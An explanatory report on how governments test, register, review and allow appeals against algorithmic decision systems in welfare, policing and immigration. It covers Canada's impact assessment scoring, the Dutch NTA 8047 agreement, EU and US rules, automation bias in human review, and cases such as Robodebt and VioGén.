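Dutch officials have had guides to such checks for years. TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) lists a handbook on non-discrimination that the interior ministry commissioned in 2021, Amsterdam's Fairness Handbook of 2022 and a national Algorithm Framework from 2024. The Dutch Human Rights Board's *New review framework against discrimination by risk profiling* (2025) announced another framework, for preventing discrimination based on race and nationality.

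The newest guide is NTA 8047, a "Dutch technical agreement", which is a set of voluntary rules on a subject that has no formal standard yet. According to Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026), it covers profiling systems that do not count as AI under the European Union's AI Act, such as a fixed rule for selecting files. The student finance agency's three criteria were a system of this kind.

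Thirty-five organisations, including the Dutch tax authority, spent more than a year on the agreement. TNO, a research organisation, helped to write it, and its *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) describes a 65-page document that officials can use as a checklist. They work through the algorithm's purpose, its data and assumptions, testing and monitoring, and finally transparency and accountability. One minimum requirement is *demographic parity*, which means the people selected should resemble the population. If 10% of residents have a migration background, so should roughly 10% of the people the tool selects. If the share is much higher, the organisation has to justify the difference or change the tool.

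Amsterdam chose a different definition of fairness. In the earlier example of two equally large groups, the tool with equal error rates met Amsterdam's definition but would fail a strict parity check, because group A made up 59% of the people it flagged. The agency could justify the gap by pointing out that group A made more errors, but only if random checks had shown this.

Parity also doesn't show that a tool is valid, since a lottery would pass the test. Cor Veenman, a TNO scientist who worked on the agreement, says that an algorithm that is unbiased but produces no results has also failed. An agency can run the test only if it has data on people's backgrounds, which Britain's benefits department mostly lacked when it tested its fraud model.

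An organisation can still use a system that gets a bad result under NTA 8047. Veenman says that the agreement "does not act as a referee" and that the organisation remains responsible. In July 2026 the interior ministry was still inviting organisations to join pilots, so it is too early to say whether the agreement changes what agencies do.

Agencies can also fail to follow up on tests that a supplier has already run. Ontario uses facial recognition to check the identity of people who register for its online services. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that the responsible ministry had not dealt with gaps in the supplier's test reports. It called for more testing for bias.

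### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government requires departments to complete an *algorithmic impact assessment*, a scored online questionnaire, before they launch a system that makes or supports decisions about people. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, officials complete it at the start of the design and again before the launch, then publish the final results. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risks, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce them, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for those measures, the tool lowers its risk score by 15%.

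The result, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four levels the system is in. The table lists those levels with some of the duties in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Share of risk points | Expert review | Must a person make the final decision? | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | No | None |
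| II, moderate | 26–50% | One expert | No | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | One expert | Yes | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | Two experts | Yes | Treasury Board |

No system is ruled out by its score alone. At Level IV, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, has to approve the launch, which is the closest the process comes to a veto from outside the department. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing and the accountability of senior officials, and added more detailed questions to the assessment.

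Five years after the government issued the directive, *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) counted 22 published assessments, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

One of the 22 shows how much the result depends on the person who fills in the form. Employment and Social Development Canada trained a model to clear a backlog of unemployment benefit claims awaiting recalculation. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so the department can close cases it expects to stay the same. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave the model 30 points and put it in Level I, so the department did not have to get an expert review or notify claimants.

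The official who completed the form answered that people claiming unemployment benefit are not particularly vulnerable. The official gave the same paragraph about reducing the backlog as the answer to six questions, including why the model would have little effect on people's dignity and privacy. The system got four risk points for connecting to other IT systems, and one point in its favour for not connecting to any. The department consulted nobody outside the federal government.

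The most important number on the form is also unclear. The official reported that the model was 90% accurate at spotting claims where the benefit would stay the same, but didn't explain what that rate measured. If it means that one in ten of the claims the model closes should have changed, closing 100,000 claims would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit. The official still rated the effect on people's finances as "little to no impact". Staff check some of these claims at random, and the department recalculates any claim if the claimant asks, but most people have never heard of the recalculation and so have no reason to ask.

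The immigration department's assessment of its visa tool had more outside input. The tool sorts visitor visa applications by complexity and can decide that an applicant is eligible, but only officers can refuse one. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Is This Not Enough?* that the department put the tool in Level II and rated its effect on rights as "little to no impact" because it never refuses anyone. Only nine of the 65 risk questions on the assessment form call for a long written answer, so the form gives little detail about how the tool sorts applications.

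Canada's National Research Council reviewed this tool. It approved of using a decision tree because people can follow how it reaches a result, but suggested trying more complex models as well. The department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The review made officials defend their choice in public but did not change the system. It focused mostly on the model and covered little of how officers handle applications after the tool sorts them.

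An assessment may also cover only part of a system. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists an October 2021 assessment for the feature that read proofs of vaccination in ArriveCAN, an app that travellers to Canada used during the pandemic. The app later mistakenly told some travellers to quarantine. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) found that the border agency had not taken all reasonable steps to make sure its information was accurate. The agency disagreed, but it had already expanded its testing after discovering the error.

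### Would Canada's questions have caught Robodebt?

If a Canadian department had planned an income-matching system like Australia's, its officials would first have had to decide whether the directive applied. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that use fixed rules and systems that match data for an officer, but not those that "automate calculations" or apply straightforward criteria from the law. Officials would make this decision themselves, so they could wrongly exclude income averaging by describing it as a calculation. Averaging replaced an officer's work of finding out a person's actual fortnightly income, which Australian law required. The directive also covers only systems that departments have developed, bought or significantly changed since April 2020, and it exempts the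 Canada Revenue Agency, the tax authority.

If the officials accepted that the directive applied, their score would depend on how worried they were. The "mild" column below copies the points the employment department gave its own model. The "severe" column is a rough guess at the points a sceptical official might give Robodebt.

| Area | Maximum | Mild answers | Severe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
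| Project | 22 | 2 | 14 |
| System | 17 | 0 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Impact | 52 | 9 | 43 |
| Data | 55 | 18 | 25 |
| Total | 169 | 30 (18%, Level I) | 92 (54%, Level III) |

The department could still earn the 15% reduction by keeping good logs, writing down its procedures and protecting people's privacy. This would lower the severe score from 92 points to 78, or 46%, and move the system down to Level II. The system would no longer need the department head's approval or a person to make the final decision, although the averaging would be just as wrong. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points for reducing risks, so the department could earn the reduction without consulting anyone.

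One question, whether the project needs new legal authority, addresses the central problem with Robodebt. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that income averaging might not be lawful, and an honest "yes" would have shown that Parliament had to act first. But officials who kept the legal problem out of a Cabinet paper could just as easily have answered "no".

Other questions would have made the scheme look safe. Its algorithm scores no points, because averaging is easy to explain, uses no secret code and does not learn. Data quality checks might also have found little wrong, since the yearly totals were often correct and the error came from averaging them. The employment department answered 88 questions about its model, but none was about how often the system's result matched a careful manual one. Officials who don't know an answer are told to choose the option with the lowest score, so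 a department can seem safer if it has never looked for a problem.

The requirement to publish a general description of what a system does with people's data, which applies even at Level I, would probably have helped most. If Australian officials had written in 2015 that they would spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights, welfare lawyers could have objected before the first letter went out. A vague description would have hidden the problem, though. The employment department, for example, wrote vaguely that it had applied a certain type of model "to data from EI Production systems". Approval at Level III would have helped less, because it comes from the head of the department that wants the system.

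### The European Union and the United States

Public bodies in the European Union will have a similar duty from 2 December 2027. Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires them to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI, including systems that help to decide who gets public benefits. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how staff will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must send the results to a national regulator but don't have to wait for its approval. A body could therefore record serious risks and go ahead, although regulators have separate powers to act against dangerous systems.

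The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments postponing the high-risk rules took effect six days earlier, on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, both give the new date. The rest of the high-risk rules will follow, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) projects that the law will take full effect in 2028.

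The Netherlands has piloted a similar procedure, the fundamental rights and algorithms assessment. In its report on the pilots, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended that organisations share their work, especially municipalities that use the same algorithm. This advice is sensible because more than a hundred Dutch municipalities once used the same baseless fraud scorecard. The government also asked for clarity about how the assessment relates to the many other forms officials already fill in, and whether it could satisfy Article 27.

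American rules are stricter on paper. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-21, on *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, a federal agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, the quality of its data and its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review it. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and told them to stop using high-impact AI that did not. None of the other procedures is meant to end a system's use if the required work isn't done. However, each agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers, and an agency can argue that its system is not high-impact because a score is only one of several things its staff consider.

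Neither the European nor the American rules would clearly have covered Robodebt, because both exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. Critics see this as a serious gap, since several of the worst failures involved no AI. Defenders usually argue that a law covering all rule-based systems would create too much paperwork for officials, even for things as simple as tax tables and age limits. Ordinary administrative law also applies to simple systems, as it did to Robodebt.

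A government can avoid most of the paperwork without exempting simple tools, as Canada does. Its directive applies to any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment on a decision about a person, so it covers a homemade risk score but not an age limit set by law. Even this may be too narrow. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’* reports that internal reviewers warned the government about the directive's limited scope. In Europe, NTA 8047 fills part of the gap, but only for Dutch organisations that choose to use it.

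### Public registers

A public register lists the systems a government uses, so journalists, lawyers and claimants know what to ask about. The agency writes its own entry, and nobody has to approve the system first. Some entries get little checking. The Dutch entry for Smart Check, for example, still lists benefits that the pilot disproved.

Other register entries are incomplete. *Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research (TNO)*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes a tool that looks for biased language in descriptions of people's skills. The field for its impact assessment is "not filled in". A tool like this may not need an assessment, but a reader can't tell whether TNO decided it was unnecessary or never considered it.

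Britain requires central government departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools, and one of these records covers Consult. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records had been published by January.

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 federal organisations. About 86% of the systems were for internal use, and 21% used personal information. Nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. Many entries for software that classifies documents or people did not mention that it could make mistakes or explain how staff learn to notice them. The study concludes that the register offers "visibility without contestability", because people can find out that a system exists but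 not how to challenge it.

That criticism is fair for the entries about border checks and benefits. It matters less for the internal chatbots and translation tools that make up much of the register, since they make no decisions about the public. Readers can't tell from the number of entries whether departments are avoiding the impact assessment, because most of these systems don't need one. A column stating whether each system supports a decision about a person, with a link to its assessment, would let outsiders find the systems that do need one.

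### Asking the people affected

In a consultation, an agency describes the planned system to the people it will affect, or to organisations that represent them, collects their objections and decides how to respond. Australia's benefits department skipped this step with Robodebt, although a welfare charity could quickly have explained how casual workers' earnings vary. Amsterdam's Participation Council got the city to remove some inputs from Smart Check but could not stop the project. In Canada, departments earn points for consulting, and the peer review guide by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) recommends involving affected groups "where possible".

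For the visa tool, Das, Ahmed and colleagues also read applicants' Reddit posts, which suggest what such people might add. Applicants compared waiting times, guessed how much money their bank accounts needed to show, and tried to work out why officers had refused them. One woman wanted her parents with her when she gave birth in November, and was afraid that another refusal would hurt their chances later. A refusal looks reversible on a form because people can apply again, but by then the baby would have been born. Posts about visitor visas made up only about 5% of those collected, people who write on such forums are probably not typical, and the posts can't show whether the tool caused any of the delays. But they suggest that officials could have asked applicants, before rating the impact, whether applying again would undo the harm of a refusal.

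When an assessment or consultation takes place matters as much as who takes part. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research on impact assessments of all kinds, found several studies in which the assessment came after the main decisions. Consultation can also come too late if an agency asks people about a system it has already bought.

Checking a system before it is used takes money and goodwill. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe a community-based assessment of a pilot in San José, California, that used software to interpret images. A front-page newspaper story about the pilot appeared during the assessment. Young and Kneese ask who should pay for such assessments and what an organisation will do with the evidence.

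### Who checks the answers?

Critics of these procedures object that agencies assess their own systems. Benoit Deshaies, a Canadian official who helped to oversee the questionnaire, partly agrees. He told Kaye that the quality of the assessments varied, and departments do not have to work with his team. He and his colleague Dawn Hall say the assessments have improved, especially where departments involve lawyers and specialists in the service as well as programmers. An outside assessor would also depend on the agency for most of the facts. Still, the employment department's assessment contains mistakes that anyone could find in an hour. A central team could read a random sample of assessments and send back the bad ones at little cost.

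Another objection is that officials will fill in the form only to comply with the rules. *CIMM* (2023), a briefing note from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, records that the department received a perfect score for complying with the directive. The score measured whether the department had followed the procedure, and applicants could still find its decisions baffling.

Dutch ministers have used the same worry to argue against compulsion. The state commission against discrimination developed a test for public bodies, in which staff spend four group sessions looking for ways their own procedures could treat people unfairly. About 40 bodies used it in six months. Parliament wanted to make the test compulsory, but *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (DutchNews, 2026) reports that the home affairs minister, Pieter Heerma, refused. He said the test was too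 new, compulsion could weaken its effect, and some organisations had their own versions. The government will instead spend more than €4.3 million promoting it. The commission thinks scandals like the one over childcare benefits will keep happening without a compulsory test. Heerma may be right that reluctant staff do a worse job, but agencies that see no problem with their procedures are the least likely to volunteer.

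An impact assessment can be useful to people outside government even if officials complete it reluctantly. William Tao, a Canadian immigration lawyer and critic of the assessments, was surprised when the immigration department published an analysis of a tool for sorting young people's work permit applications. Lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms*, which draws on a trial in British healthcare, also defends impact assessments as a way to put general principles into practice.

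Pre-launch checklists would do less harm if they included a test that a system could fail. An agency could compare a random sample of results with careful manual decisions, publish the share that differed, and cancel the launch if that share was above a limit set in advance. Income averaging failed a comparison of this kind before Robodebt began, but no rule required anyone to stop the launch.

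## Do human review, explanations and appeals protect people?

Testing a system before launch can show how often it goes wrong, but not which of its later decisions will be wrong. Governments therefore also promise protections in individual cases, such as review by an official, an explanation from the agency, or a right to appeal. These protections work only if somebody notices the mistake and has the power to correct it.

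### Why reviewers agree with the computer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer may act on a bad recommendation, or miss a problem because the system gave no warning. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

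In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) cites both cases in arguing that governments should stop treating human review as their main safeguard. He examined 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings. Some restrict only fully automated decisions, so an agency can avoid the limit by having somebody click "approve". Others stress that officials may depart from the tool's result, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green thinks most research shows that people can't oversee algorithms reliably. If so, requiring review can do harm, because it reassures the public that a flawed tool is safe and shifts the blame from the managers who chose the tool to the clerk who accepted its result. He would require agencies to justify the tool in writing, show evidence that their form of review works, and get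 public approval before using it.

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using 24 facts about each unemployed person to sort them into three groups. About 30% were placed in the group for people with serious difficulties, such as disability or addiction, and got very little help. Clerks could reject the computer's choice, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early figures suggest they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider the result, and they worried about what supervisors would do if somebody later questioned a change.

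Spanish police rarely change the risk levels set by VioGén, a system that uses 35 questions to judge whether a woman faces further violence from a partner or ex-partner. Officers may adjust the level, but an outside audit, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, found that they kept it in 95% of cases. The level affects how soon police check on the woman. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman whose rating in January 2025 meant a follow-up within 30 days rather than within a week. She died in a fire at her home three weeks later, and police arrested her ex-partner.

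A 95% agreement rate doesn't prove automation bias, though, because a perfect reviewer would also keep 95% of the results from a tool that was right 95% of the time. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) cites a count of 247 women killed after a police assessment, 55 of whom the system had rated at low or negligible risk. These were terrible misses, but the count doesn't show how often officers had information that should have changed the rating. Spain reformed the system in 2025, partly to make officers record more about each woman's circumstances.

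### Do overrides improve decisions?

A software fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool gave researchers a rare chance to see whether staff could spot wrong scores. The program miscalculated some inputs, often recording a zero by mistake, so staff saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been. Among reports displayed with a score of 11 to 15 out of 20, staff investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The highest scores triggered a "mandatory" investigation unless a supervisor agreed to skip it. Staff investigated 66% of the reports with this flag, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

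The staff corrected some errors but not all. About 45% of mistaken flags led to an investigation, a higher rate than for the average report, although some of those families' true scores may have been just below the cut-off.

When bail judges in a large American city overrode an algorithm's recommendations, nine in ten did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had tossed a coin. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, for example, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested if the algorithm had released the 70% it rated safest. Overrides raised this misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. In a survey, the tenth of judges who beat the algorithm put more weight on facts it lacked,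 such as mental illness, drug use and financial resources, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race.

By contrast, *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai, 2024) found that showing a judge a different tool's risk score did not make cash-bail decisions more accurate, but that replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse. The study was a randomised trial covering 1,891 cases and only one judge. An agency can't assume that overrides help or that they do harm, because their effect depends on its own tool and staff.

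Deferring too much to algorithms may not be the usual problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on judges and found that they often overrode the tools, that the tools had modest effects at most, and that there was little sign of over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in about 4%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

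Advice can also influence people by protecting them from blame. The economist Albright found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, lenient bail decisions rose by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that a judge who follows the advice is less exposed to blame if the defendant reoffends. People may partly blame the tool for the judge's mistake, the reverse of Green's fear that reviewers will be blamed for the tool's mistakes.

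Green's doubts about human review are justified for the Polish job centres, and most of the bail judges did no better. But the staff in Allegheny County showed that review can work, as did the Colorado social workers, who seem to have protected children better with a score than without one.

### What a reviewer needs

Human reviewers need enough time to check each case. Suppose 20 reviewers each work 140 hours a month, and the system sends them 10,000 cases a month, which leaves less than 17 minutes for each. If a proper check takes an hour, they can examine 2,800 cases and must approve the rest almost unread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that having people approve every decision turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

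They also need information that doesn't come from the tool. Allegheny's staff had the details of the call and the family's original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New recruits who have always had a score may be less able to decide without one. Britain's benefits department uses a tool that matches claimants' medical details to help staff decide on a sickness benefit. According to Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, the department admits in its risk assessment that staff might simply accept the tool's suggestions.

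The question managers ask reviewers also matters. Neither Allegheny's staff nor the Dutch officials who checked childcare benefits could see what had raised a score. But Allegheny's staff had to decide how serious a report was, while the Dutch officials were looking for mistakes.

Reviewers need the authority to change a tool's result, which Australia's aged care assessors lack. Reviewers must also be free to apply the law rather than the tool's rules. Michigan's staff followed the same rules as the program, so they repeated its mistakes.

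Finally, reviewers must not be put at a disadvantage for disagreeing with the tool. If an agency requires a written reason for every override but none for agreement, busy staff have a motive to agree. The agency could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of overrides and agreements.

An agency can test whether its reviewers meet these conditions by mixing in cases with scores it knows are wrong and counting how many they catch. The fault in Allegheny created such a test by accident. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to the X-ray screen.

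The *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts Australia's federal laws, tells departments that a law authorising automated decisions must name a person with ultimate responsibility for them, usually a minister or a senior official. This is a step towards putting responsibility higher up and partly addresses Green's complaint about blame, but the named person will have seen almost none of the decisions.

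### Three ways to explain a decision

An agency can give a short statement of reasons, publish its formula, or show a person the calculation for their own case. In the earlier example, a woman lost her job in December and got a false debt because Robodebt averaged her income.

| Form of explanation | What she might read | What she could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | "Your employer reported more income than you declared." | Very little, because this is true |
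| Formula | Yearly income ÷ 26, minus $150, times 0.50, for each fortnight on benefits | That the agency averages income, if she knows how benefits work |
| Worked calculation | "We assumed you earned $500 in each fortnight from January to June." | That she had no job in those months |

The worked calculation is the most helpful explanation for the person affected. The formula is more useful to a welfare lawyer, who can see that it will produce false debts for people with irregular work, so an agency should provide both. Neither would show that a model treats one group more harshly, because that requires comparing many cases.

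People may accept an explanation without being able to judge the decision. In a 2016 experiment by René Kizilcec, students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading system less, unless it explained its procedure. Giving them more detail removed this benefit. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Facebook's news feed in which explanations helped users understand the system but not judge whether its output was correct. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people more willing to follow wrong recommendations, and one in which explanations unrelated to how the algorithm worked increased trust.

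An agency could therefore make its decisions more acceptable by giving plausible explanations that don't help anyone find mistakes. However, many of these experiments asked people to judge cases other than their own, whereas a claimant who reads that she earned $500 in a certain fortnight knows whether it is true.

Worked calculations suit fixed rules but not a model like Rotterdam's, which added up the outputs of 500 decision trees. For such a model, the agency can instead tell people which change in their details would have changed the result. "You would not have been selected if your Dutch were fluent" is easy to understand and reveals what is wrong with the model. But many changes might have altered the result, and the agency could choose to report the least embarrassing one.

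Officials often object that people will cheat if a system's rules are published. After a legal fight, the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon published the job centres' questions and scoring rules. AlgorithmWatch says this helped unemployed people understand the system and helped some of them game it. The objection has some force when an agency is choosing whom to inspect, but much less when it is calculating a debt, because a claimant who knows the formula still can't change the earnings on her payslips.

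### Why few appeals prove little

Agencies sometimes point to a low number of appeals as evidence that their decisions are sound. Two agencies can have the same number of successful appeals and very different error rates:

| | Careful agency | Careless agency |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of wronged people who appeal and win | 50% | 5% |
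| Successful appeals | 500 | 500 |
| Errors left uncorrected | 500 | 9,500 |

Appeal rates can be very low. Many older Americans get their public health insurance through private plans, which must approve some treatments in advance. KFF, a health research organisation, found that patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of refusals in 2023, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. This suggests that many people who could have won never appealed, although the share of all refusals that were wrong may be below 80%, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. To estimate its true error rate, an agency has to recheck a random sample of its decisions, including those that nobody disputed.

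Some people don't appeal because they don't know there is anything to challenge. Eticas reports that only 35% of women knew their VioGén score. Others have no right to appeal. Unemployed people in Poland could not challenge the group they were assigned to, although a clerk had to fit each answer about what was keeping them out of work into one of 22 options. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that no legal rules governed these judgments. A right of appeal may not reassure people much, as it hardly changed views of AI in the British survey.

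A stronger protection is to make the agency prove a debt before collecting it, the reverse of what Robodebt did. Suppose an agency suspects 1,000 people of owing $2,000 each, and 700 really do. If it bills everyone, and one in five of the 300 wrongly billed people appeals and wins, the other 240 pay a total of $480,000 they don't owe. If it must first check every case with employers at $50 each, it spends $50,000. If it also has to drop 100 real debts for lack of evidence, it loses another $200,000. The total cost to the agency is then $250,000, and no one has to pay or appeal a debt they don't owe.

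Sometimes only the claimant has the evidence, such as receipts from a childminder. An agency can reasonably ask her for them, but it is much less reasonable to start collecting the alleged debt while she looks, or to treat one missing receipt as proof that she owes a year's benefit. American law already applies this principle to stopping welfare payments. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, a state has had to offer a hearing first, because a family without income can't wait for a later one.

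### What European and British law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person explicitly consents to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Benefits agencies usually rely on the last exception. A separate directive sets a similar rule for the police.

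Under European guidelines, an agency can't avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", for example by adding a reviewer who changes nothing. But the Dutch data protection authority's paper *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledged that nobody had yet fully defined what makes a review meaningful. According to Computer Weekly, Amsterdam's appeal court found that Uber's dismissal of drivers did not involve meaningful human input, partly because the staff concerned did not necessarily know enough to affect the result.

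In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to someone else. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that officials nearly always follow, although the case concerned two separate companies and a government can still authorise such a system by law.

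In February 2025 the court ruled on explanations in the case of a woman who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract in Austria because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to know how the system had used her data to reach its result. Showing her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not, because she could not understand it. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

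Like Article 22, this right covers only automated decisions, so it can disappear once an official plays a real part. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap by giving people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, even if an official made the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, mainly to make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal kept the exception for decisions authorised by law, so it would change little for benefits decisions.

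Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people. The main restriction now applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. The government argued that the old rule was unclear and discouraged organisations from automating routine decisions that people want quickly. It said these safeguards would protect people.

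Before the law passed, Computer Weekly reported critics' objections that ordinary data can act as a proxy for sensitive data and that the law would let ministers redefine meaningful human involvement. The law changes less for benefits than it might seem, because a 1998 act already allowed computers to decide claims. The government also reasonably argues that a ban protects nobody if a token reviewer satisfies it. But most of the safeguards it relies on apply only after the decision and depend on the affected person using them, so they have the same weakness as appeals.

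### Audit and compensation

An independent auditor can find errors that no single appeal would reveal, but only with access to the system. From 2018, Eticas offered the Spanish ministry a free, confidential audit of VioGén several times, but the ministry did not accept. Eticas then reconstructed what it could from interviews and public records. The ministry's head of research in this area dismissed the results because Eticas had not used the system's data, which the ministry had withheld. He also told the BBC that an outside audit could put women recorded in the system at risk. That concern is serious, but a public auditor working on the ministry's premises could address it.

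Poland's Supreme Audit Office could examine the job centres because it oversees public spending. It found their scoring system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be put in the group that got the least help. In 2018 the constitutional court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system could use. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

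*Getting people involved in welfare automation*, from AUTO-WELF, a research project in eight European countries, recommends an "algorithm ombudsman" in every EU state and a European register that includes simple rule-based systems. An ombudsman would need the power to demand code, data and legal advice, and officials who withhold them would need to face penalties. Australia's Ombudsman had no such guarantee when he examined Robodebt, and officials misled him.

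Compensation often comes late and reaches few of the people harmed. Only about 3,000 people shared Michigan's $20 million settlement, which amounts to about $500 for each of the state's roughly 40,000 wrong accusations. A settlement that small gives a state little financial reason to test its next system more carefully. European data protection law entitles people to compensation when an organisation breaks the rules, but they must show that the breach harmed them, which is difficult if they never learned how the system reached its decision.

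Paying everyone a fixed sum is quicker, but the Dutch government seems to have paid many parents who did not qualify. A better approach would separate the refund from the compensation. The agency knows whose money it took under a faulty rule, so it can return that money with interest without waiting for applications. People who lost a home or a job because of the error could then claim more, with evidence. The Dutch student finance agency promised such refunds when it reversed every decision based on its profile, including those that students had never challenged.
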